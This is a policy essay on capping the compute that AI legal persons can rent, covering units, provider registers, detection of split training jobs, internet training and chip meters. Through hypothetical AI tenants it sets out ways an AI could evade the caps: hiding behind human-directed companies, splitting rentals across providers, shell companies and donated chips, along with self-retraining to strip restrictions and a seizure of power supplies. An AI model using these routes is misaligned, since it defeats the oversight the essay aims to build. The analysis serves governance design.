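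Goemans and colleagues want rules on models to continue, with more attention to the companies, agents and cloud services that use the models. Most of these researchers work for Google DeepMind, which is subject to such rules, so they have an interest in the outcome, but their argument rests mainly on published results. They also concede that base models may remain the main constraint on performance, in which case training thresholds would lose less of their value.

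Ansari looked for alternatives and rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Major providers already sold the underlying technology for 15 of them. One researcher made the ratings, and a second checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five. More importantly, the ratings assume that the deployer, the organisation that runs the model, cooperates. An AI legal person that rents chips to run its own parameters is its own deployer, and it could also retrain itself to remove any restrictions inside the model. Controls outside the model would still work, including a cloud provider's power to limit the chips.

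### When inference is part of training

Developers now improve models largely by running them, which complicates any law that restricts training but not inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each task, which is inference, and updating its parameters takes little time by comparison. Chips that spend most of their time producing attempts would look to a cloud provider much like chips serving customers.

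This also reduces the need for closely linked chips. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that reinforcement learning requires fewer parameter updates between machines than ordinary training, which makes it easier to spread over distant sites. Tenant 4 could have all three of its clusters attempt tasks and send the graded results to one of them for the updates, which would mostly remove the obstacle that made a joint training run hard.

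Inference also produces synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. If the 1,000 worked answers used for s1 were each 5,000 tokens long, a server with DeepSeek's throughput could write a set of that size in about ten minutes. Most of the effort goes into choosing good questions and discarding wrong answers, which takes more inference.

Finally, AI agents do part of AI research, using inference to write software for the next model. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. Tenant 2 could have its 10,800 agents work on designing a successor for a year without starting a training run, then train for a few days. A legislature that wants to prevent an AI from building a successor would therefore also have to monitor large-scale inference, at least by asking what it is for.

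### Why a shortage of chips might keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein rely on trade between humans and AIs to keep the peace. Restricting inference affects that trade because what humans can sell depends on how short of compute the AIs are.

Humans could sell resources at first, but once the AIs had bought what they wanted, humans would have to sell their work. Humans may stay better than AIs at some jobs for a while, particularly physical jobs or those for which training data is hard to get. Salib and Goldstein expect this advantage to end eventually, and base their argument on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

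In one example, a lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. Although the lawyer is twice as fast, she hires the accountant because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings.

In the AI version, a system's goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. It is better than humans at both finding primes and maintaining its own servers. But each hour of compute it spends steering a repair robot is an hour it doesn't spend on primes. If that hour is valuable enough, the AI gains by having a human look after the servers in exchange for something that takes little compute to produce, perhaps a vaccine formula.

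The lawyer is short of time, but an AI can copy itself, so it must be limited by something else, most likely chips or energy. An AI short of chips can save them by hiring humans, who use almost none. If it is short of energy, hiring humans doesn't help, because they need energy to live and the AI would use less by doing the work itself. It would then have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and, in the paper's words, "let humans starve in the dark".

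This kind of trade can last as long as the AI is short of something humans need little of and always has a valuable use for more of it. Greater intelligence doesn't end the trade, because a more capable AI loses more by spending an hour of compute on a minor job and so gains more by delegating it. Salib and Goldstein also think a powerful AI might solve an energy shortage by developing fusion power, after which chips would again be the limit.

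For now, chips cost much more than the electricity to run them. Electricity would account for $6 million of the $138 million that Tenant 2 would spend to own and run 2,000 chips for three years. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and all those chips need electricity. If chip factories continue to expand faster than power stations, energy could become the limit on computing power.

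### What a cap would do to that trade

A cap on an AI's total compute would preserve the shortage the argument depends on. Suppose each of Tenant 2's agents earns $20 an hour and a human bookkeeper charges $15. Without a cap, Tenant 2 would rent more chips and run another agent to do the books for 48 cents an hour. With a cap, it would have to take an agent off work that earns $20 an hour, so, like the lawyer, it would save $5 an hour by hiring the bookkeeper.

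This works only if Tenant 2 can't buy the bookkeeping from another AI. A human-owned company with no cap could run the agent and sell the service for a dollar. Tenant 2 would then be trading with humans who own chips rather than with human bookkeepers. Comparative advantage implies that some exchange remains worthwhile, but it doesn't determine how many people will share in it or whether their wages will cover food and rent. Salib and Goldstein call their example a toy model and say that human prosperity is possible but not guaranteed.

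Even when the AI wants to hire a human, it has to use inference to instruct them and check their work. If an agent has to spend an hour supervising each hour of bookkeeping, hiring saves no compute, however scarce the AI's compute is.

A cap also limits the AI's access to compute, the thing it most wants to buy. Humans could no longer lawfully offer compute beyond the cap in exchange for, say, a vaccine. In Salib and Goldstein's model, cooperation becomes more valuable to the AI than a surprise attack after 1,667 trades. If a cap cut the AI's gain per trade from 3 units to 1, that would take more than 5,000 trades. The AI would also have more to gain from attacking, because the chips it couldn't rent would still exist in other people's data centres.

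Banning AIs from renting any compute, as well as from owning chips, would be much worse. An AI that could neither buy nor rent compute would have little use for money, so it would gain almost nothing from contracts, and fines would not deter it. A cap on renting could avoid this if it left AI tenants enough compute to keep running and let them earn some more, and if it rose over time under rules they knew in advance, so that they would gain more by waiting than by fighting.

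## Can total rented compute be capped across providers and countries?

Tenant 2, the AI business, does not need to train a model, so only a rule about total use would limit it. A usage cap limits the total compute a tenant may use in a period for any purpose, so nobody would have to distinguish training from inference to apply it. But the legislature would have to choose a unit of measurement, and somebody would have to add up what each tenant rents from different companies in different countries.

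### What the cap should count

Suppose the cap equals 1,000 H100-class chips running all year. A legislature could write it in four units.

| Unit | The example cap | What happens as chips improve |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 8.76 million a year | A tenant that moves from H100s to B200s gets 2.5 times the compute |
| FLOP | 1.26 × 10^25 a year | Compute stays the same, but better software gets more out of it |
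| TPP | 16 million at any moment | Compute stays the same, because 400 B200s replace 1,000 H100s |
| Money | $22.8 million a year | The cap buys 2.2 times as much after three years if compute keeps getting cheaper, and less whenever rents rise |

Chip-hours are the easiest unit to count, because providers charge for them. But a cap set in chip-hours would allow more computation with each new generation of chips, without any change in the law, and AI tenants would have a reason to bid for the newest chips.

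A cap on spending would be even less stable. Rents for older chips rose by 30% to 50% in one quarter of 2026, which would have cut the number of chips allowed under the example cap to between 670 and 770. A spending cap would also miss barter, as in Salib and Goldstein's leading example, where an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for compute.

FLOP measure the computing a tenant does, but an invoice shows how long the tenant had its chips, not how heavily it used them. To count FLOP, the provider would have to read the chips' activity counters or assume an average speed, such as the 40% of peak used for the four tenants. If it read the counters, a tenant could hoard idle chips without using any of its allowance. The count also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number.

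Total processing performance (TPP) avoids these problems because each chip model has a fixed TPP, whether the chip is busy or idle. But TPP measures speed, so a yearly cap would need to multiply it by the hours rented. The example comes to 140 billion TPP-hours a year, and a provider could calculate a tenant's total from its invoices.

None of these units accounts for improvements in software, so the same allowance will train a more capable model each year. TPP also doesn't measure memory, which often limits inference. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Under the earlier assumptions about long tasks, a server with eight H200s can hold about 113 agents, compared with 43 for eight H100s, so Tenant 2 could more than double its workforce within the same cap. A regulator would have to review the cap regularly.

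The cap should also cover output that a tenant buys. Otherwise Tenant 2 could reach its limit and then pay another company to run its model. At DeepSeek's reported speed, a server with eight chips generates about 31 million tokens an hour, so a regulator could count 31 million purchased tokens as eight chip-hours. This rate would be wrong for much larger or smaller models, but using it would be better than leaving purchased output uncounted.

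### A limit at any moment or a yearly total

The example cap can apply to the number of chips a tenant has at any moment, or to its total over a year.

| Tenant | Chips at once (limit 1,000) | Chip-hours in twelve months (limit 8.76 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant 1, an AI trader | 8 | 0.07 million |
| Tenant 2, an AI business | 2,000 | 17.5 million; reaches the limit after 182 days |
| Tenant 3, an AI developer | 10,000 | 21.6 million; reaches the limit after 36 days |
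| Tenant 4, a company with human directors | 1,800 in total, 600 from each provider | 15.8 million in total; reaches the limit after 203 days |

If the limit applied to the number of chips rented at any moment, Tenant 3 would need 900 days for its 90-day training run. If only the yearly total were limited, it could still rent all 10,000 chips and do 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP in the 36 days before its allowance ran out, which is more than the European threshold for a systemic-risk model. If the count restarted every January, it could begin in late November, continue on the new year's allowance, and finish four fifths of its run in 73 days. Counting over any twelve consecutive months would prevent it from using two allowances back to back, but would still allow the first 36 days.

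A limit on the compute rented at any one time is therefore the better protection against a successor. It also restricts how many copies of an AI can work at once. The example cap leaves room for about 5,400 agents on long tasks, while a yearly total alone would let an AI run 54,000 of them for five weeks.

But a limit on the number of chips rented at any moment is hard on an ordinary business, whose customers need more compute at midday than at night. The legislature could combine it with a limit on average use, allowing at most 2,000 chips at any moment and an average of at most 1,000 over twelve months. Tenant 2 could then vary its use with customer demand, though it would still lose half its yearly compute, and Tenant 3 would need at least six months to use a year's allowance.

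### What a provider's records show

A cloud provider already has the information needed for a TPP cap, because it bills customers by the type and number of chips and the hours used. It also records power use and data traffic, which it can use to guess what kind of work a customer is running, as Heim and colleagues explained. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that some providers also record how busy each chip's processor and memory are.

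Thousands of linked chips that run at a steady load for weeks, with little outside traffic, are probably training a model. Machines whose load follows the working day and which constantly exchange small amounts of data with the internet are probably serving customers. But Ansari notes that researchers have not systematically tested the software that makes these judgements against tenants who try to fool it. Power use alone is even less informative, because a climate simulation also draws steady power for weeks. Ansari found no published study of how often a test based on power use would raise a false alarm.

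These difficulties mostly don't matter for a usage cap, since an hour on a chip counts the same whatever the tenant does with it. The main weakness of the records is that each provider has only its own.

### Splitting a large job into small ones

In compute structuring, a tenant divides a large job among accounts or providers so that each part stays under a threshold, much as bank customers split transactions to avoid reports. A RAND Corporation analysis that Ansari cites gives the example of BLOOM, a large language model from 2022. Training it took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which a developer could in theory present as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP.

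In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) describe three ways a developer could evade limits on rented compute. The developer can train a model in stages and move the partly trained model to a new account after each one. It can train at several sites at once, with each site regularly sending its changes to the others. Or it can disguise the work, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that training looks like customer service.

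Their method rests on five assumptions:

- fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a leading model;
- providers record how much each job computes, how fast, and how much data its machines exchange;
- providers know who their customers are;
- providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body, under customer numbers instead of names;
- a developer wants its model within about 18 months, so a rule that stretches the work to three years or more is good enough.

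Seferis and Fist propose that the provider compare each job with thresholds for total compute, speed and the rate at which its machines exchange data. The provider would label a job "training" if it exceeds all three and "potentially training" if it exceeds one or two, and would treat the rest as harmless. To enforce a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist would flag jobs from 10^24, because a developer might be running many jobs that are each below the limit.

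The second step adds up the compute used by flagged jobs under one customer number if they run one after another, or if they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. The customer is referred to an inspector if the total passes the legal limit, or if the combined speed is high enough to reach that limit within three or four years. For a limit of 10^26 operations and a period of three years, that speed is about 10^18 operations a second, or the peak speed of roughly 1,060 H100s.

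Tenant 3 would fail this test on its first day, even if it moved to a new provider every month, because its 10,000 chips together run at almost ten times the speed limit. Each provider would flag Tenant 4's 600 chips after 19 days, when they could have done 10^24 operations, but 600 chips are below the speed limit. The method adds the three clusters together only if they exchange a lot of data, which they don't need to do if the hidden AI serves customers from each site. Tenant 4 would then pass as harmless.

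That is a reasonable result for a method designed to find training runs. A usage cap would be simpler to apply because it would add up all of a customer's usage under one customer number, whether or not the sites communicate.

Seferis and Fist deduce from their assumptions that the method must work, but they ran no experiments and left some thresholds for regulators to choose, so nobody knows how many innocent customers it would flag. Their best argument is that a developer can add fake activity to disguise a job but can't remove the arithmetic the job requires. The argument is weaker for data traffic, because developers keep finding ways to train with less of it. Nearly independent training is the one case they say their method can't handle. When they wrote, the internet training experiments they knew of had produced models of at most a billion parameters on four servers.

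The assumption of fewer than ten providers also does not hold for a cap on AI tenants, because many companies can rent out 600 chips, though very few can host 100,000 linked ones.

### Tenant 4 and the shared total

Tenant 4 rents 600 chips from each of three providers. Each rental is under the example cap of 1,000 chips, but the total of 1,800 is over it. If all three providers reported to the same place, the total would be easy to calculate. If one refused, the other two would still report 1,200 chips, which is over the cap. If two refused, the remaining 600 would look lawful.

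If providers reported monthly, Tenant 3 could run 10,000 chips for 30 days, enough for 10^25 FLOP, before anyone added up the totals. A better system would give each AI tenant an allowance in a central register and have providers reserve part of it before starting any machines. If one provider reserved 600 chips for Tenant 4, a second would see that only 400 remained, and once those were reserved, a third could offer none. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare compute rules to taxes, which governments can either withhold from wages in advance or recover later through an audit. Reserving an allowance is the equivalent of withholding.

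The cloud companies could run the register themselves, and Seferis and Fist think some might share information before any law requires it. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for the same customers, and the register would show each of them who was buying from the others and how much. Anthropic already worries about what its suppliers learn from its use of their machines. Competition authorities might also object.

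A government regulator is a better choice for tracking the total. It would need one running total per tenant, stored under a customer number, and would only have to answer yes or no to each request from a provider. Goemans and colleagues, who are sceptical about monitoring in the cloud, list privacy law, contracts and coordination between providers among the obstacles, and say nobody has yet studied in depth whether such monitoring is feasible. Most of their doubts concern programs that inspect what customers do, which a running total doesn't require.

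Whoever kept the register could also stop an AI from running by setting its allowance to zero. The regulator should therefore have to get a court order before reducing an allowance below what the AI needs to run. If the register broke down, existing rentals should continue.

A cap on AI legal persons would not apply to Tenant 4, because it is a company with human directors. A limit of 1,000 chips on every customer would cover it, but would also stop thousands of ordinary businesses from growing. A compromise would be to record the total for every customer renting more than a few hundred chips, but cap only AI tenants. Tenant 4's three providers would then learn that their small customer was renting 1,800 chips in total, and they might ask about its owners and funding, which none of them had reason to do before. A cautious AI could respond by setting up three companies with different directors,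 and the register would again depend on the identity checks behind each customer number.

### Foreign clouds and private clusters

A register works only where providers must use it. Customers can move to providers in less regulated countries, as Ansari notes, and immigration rules would not stop an AI from doing so. A country that ignored the cap would earn rent from AI systems that had reached their limit at home. Few countries could respond as the United States did in November 2026, by attaching conditions to chips that foreign data centres need.

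Chips that an owner lends for free produce no invoices. A wealthy human admirer could buy 2,000 H100s, put them in a warehouse and let an AI use them without charge. The AI would neither own nor rent chips, so neither an ownership ban nor a cap on rentals would apply. The legislature could extend the cap to any compute an AI uses, but it would then rely on the warehouse owner to report that use.

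An inspector could look for such clusters by their electricity use. The electricity company would certainly know that the warehouse was drawing about 2.8 megawatts, roughly as much as 2,000 American homes, but plenty of factories use that much. Ansari says infrared images can also reveal undeclared data centres by their heat, though this is more useful for a site with 100,000 chips than for a single warehouse.

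Individuals can also pool their chips, and then there may be no company to inspect.

### Training over the internet

A fast private network can make it practical to train one model across distant sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes networked data centres working together on a single training job, and GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the two sites about 700 miles apart, joined by high-speed fibre-optic cables. Nvidia reports training a 340-billion-parameter model across separate data centres at over 96% of the speed of a single site. However, a network of this kind belongs to one large company and is easy to find.

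Ordinary internet connections are far slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 over home connections would take about 5,000 years with standard methods. Researchers have dealt with this mainly by exchanging model updates less often and compressing them.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest such run by compute reported by mid-2026. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during the run, which was coordinated through a blockchain, a shared public record that no single company controls. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) reports about 20 participants, each with eight B200 chips. Each participant trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps, then shared a summary of the changes that was less than 1/146 of their full size, or roughly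 2 gigabytes. Validators checked whether each summary improved the model and excluded participants whose work did not, so strangers could cooperate without trusting one another.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6% but did somewhat better on several other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Clark thinks the new model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a little old-fashioned now.

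Two other runs that finished in 2026 set different records. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits the model so that each participant holds only a few layers and can take part with a home graphics card. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) reports a run on a larger model than Covenant-72B. That run also split the model, but it was stopped after two days to save money. The table's compute estimates assume 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of text, a standard rule that Seferis and Fist also use.

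| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | About 160 B200s |
| Pluralis-8B, on Agora | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 contributors' machines, mostly home graphics cards, over 40 days |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 48 older A100s in five US data centres |

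Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the computing specified in the European threshold. A tenant with 1,000 H100s, the most the example cap allows, could do that much computing in two weeks and 26 times as much in a year. An AI would therefore gain little at present by using computers over the internet to get around the cap.

Epoch AI found that the compute used in internet training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for the largest runs of all. If that growth continued from Covenant-72B, an internet run would pass the example cap's yearly total in the spring of 2027. Epoch AI expects the growth to last another three to six years, but it doubts that internet runs will catch up with the leading developers this decade, because volunteers and small companies would have to gather an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins,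 once reached a speed that would allow a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a run spread over 10,000 separate machines would need about six times as much compute as one in a data centre for the same result.

How these runs communicate matters as much to a regulator as their size. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged data through an online storage service rather than directly, each uploading its own summaries and downloading everyone else's. Seferis and Fist's method adds up simultaneous jobs that exchange data, but a provider would have seen only a customer using a storage company. The provider might still have noticed a regular pattern, because each participant downloaded up to about 40 gigabytes after every round.

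Cruz's run comes closest to what a capped AI tenant might try. The developers rented single chips from several cloud providers, at as little as $1.25 an hour, and trained at about 65% of the speed of a data centre. No provider supplied more than a few dozen chips, and a register of customers with several hundred chips would not have included the run. Forty-eight old chips can't train anything dangerous in a reasonable time, but Cruz plans to open the system to strangers' machines.

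In practice, training of this kind often has a single point that a regulator can target, although Ansari describes it as having no off switch because there is no such point. Pluralis, the company behind Agora, ran a gatekeeper program that admitted every new machine, and it hosted the services that saved copies of the model. A court could have ordered the company to stop. But the published code lets somebody else start a run without a gatekeeper, so a court order works only against organisers who can be found.

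### Meters and locks in the chip

If bills can't be relied on, chips could measure compute use directly. Ansari reviews several designs, including one in which each chip contains thousands of tiny security circuits with an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuits stop the chip until an authority sends a new licence. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts a separate guard processor in a sealed case between the AI chip and everything else. This processor is easier to protect but might slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters that H100s already have, but engineers built those for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's built-in software can access them.

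A tenant has no physical access to the machines it rents, so the meter would mainly have to resist tampering by their owner. Ansari argues that an imperfect meter would be enough if it made cheating cost more than complying for companies and criminal groups, and left evidence when a government cheated. Even a state laboratory that can alter chips one at a time could not alter thousands, although it might hide a flaw in the design before the chips are made.

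A meter on a chip records how much computing the chip does but not which customer it is for. A cloud company's chips might serve Tenant 2 in the morning and a hospital in the afternoon. To cap a tenant's usage, each licence would have to name the tenant and draw on its allowance in the central register. The cap would then no longer depend on the provider's honesty, but it would still need the register.

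The larger problem is that metered chips would take years to become common. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop metering features, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them. If work began at the start of 2027, metered chips would become common sometime between mid-2032 and 2035. Until then, millions of chips without meters would remain in use.

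One proposal would slow the connections between chips instead, so that nobody could join small groups of chips into a large cluster. Training over the internet weakens this idea, and slower connections would hardly affect inference.

### Registers of chips and agreements between states

A register of chips is closer to practical than a meter in each chip. Every advanced chip would have a number, and its owner would report each sale and move. Fewer than two dozen factories could make these chips in 2023, so the records could start there. If the register showed 2,000 H100s in a warehouse, the police could ask the warehouse's owner what they were being used for.

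Chips could also help prove their location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Such a system, with a few dozen servers around the world, would cost under $1 million over several years, according to one study that Ansari cites. It would show that a chip had moved to another country, but not who was using it.

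The least demanding agreement between countries would be to recognise one another's registers and share each AI tenant's total. Tenant 4 would then have one total across all three countries, as long as it used one company. Each government could check its own data centres, and inspectors from the others could visit. Ansari rates inspections as possible now, though they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring.

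Treaties that let foreigners control chips directly are much less likely. Whoever could switch off chips remotely, at present mostly the United States, would have power over every country that depended on them. Some researchers suggest requiring a majority of governments to consent to a shutdown, but nobody has worked out a detailed design. Ansari finds that the tools most useful for checking compliance with a treaty, such as meters in chips and proofs of how a model was trained, are the least developed. These tools also depend on a handful of companies making nearly all advanced chips. If China builds its own chip industry, a rule that works through American suppliers will reach fewer machines, and one model Ansari cites suggests that very strict export controls would encourage China to do so.

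An agreement limiting AI tenants might be easier to reach than one limiting all AI development, because governments would not have to limit their own companies. They might still disagree about which systems count as AI legal persons, particularly if some countries recognised none.

### The AI that ignores the cap

A common objection to rules for AI systems is that only well-behaved systems will obey them. An AI that wants power badly enough to be dangerous will not obey a legal limit of 1,000 chips.

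But the cap would also bind the provider, a company with a known address, bank accounts and a continuing need for chips and electricity. To rent 10,000 chips, a lawbreaking AI would have to deceive a provider or find one willing to break the law. A register makes deception harder, because the provider has to check it before starting the machines. It also gives honest providers a simple defence, since they can show that they checked and that the rental was approved.

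The penalty has to be large compared with the rent. Tenant 3 pays about $56 million for its 90 days, so a fine like the $500,000 that changed American banks' behaviour in the 1980s would cost the provider less than 1% of its income from the deal. If regulators caught one violation in five, the fine would have to be more than five times the provider's profit to make cheating unprofitable on average. Losing the right to buy new chips would deter a cloud company more than most fines.

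This answer works well for Tenant 3 but poorly for Tenant 4, whose providers can comply fully with the law and still serve a hidden AI. Penalties on providers also would not reach the owner of a private warehouse or several hundred strangers with home graphics cards.

A tighter cap also gives more AI systems a reason to hide. A registered Tenant 2 would lose half its chips under the example cap. If it hired directors and became a company like Tenant 4, it could keep all 2,000, but it would depend on people who could expose it. An AI that hides this way also gives up the contracts and property rights that were supposed to give it something to lose.
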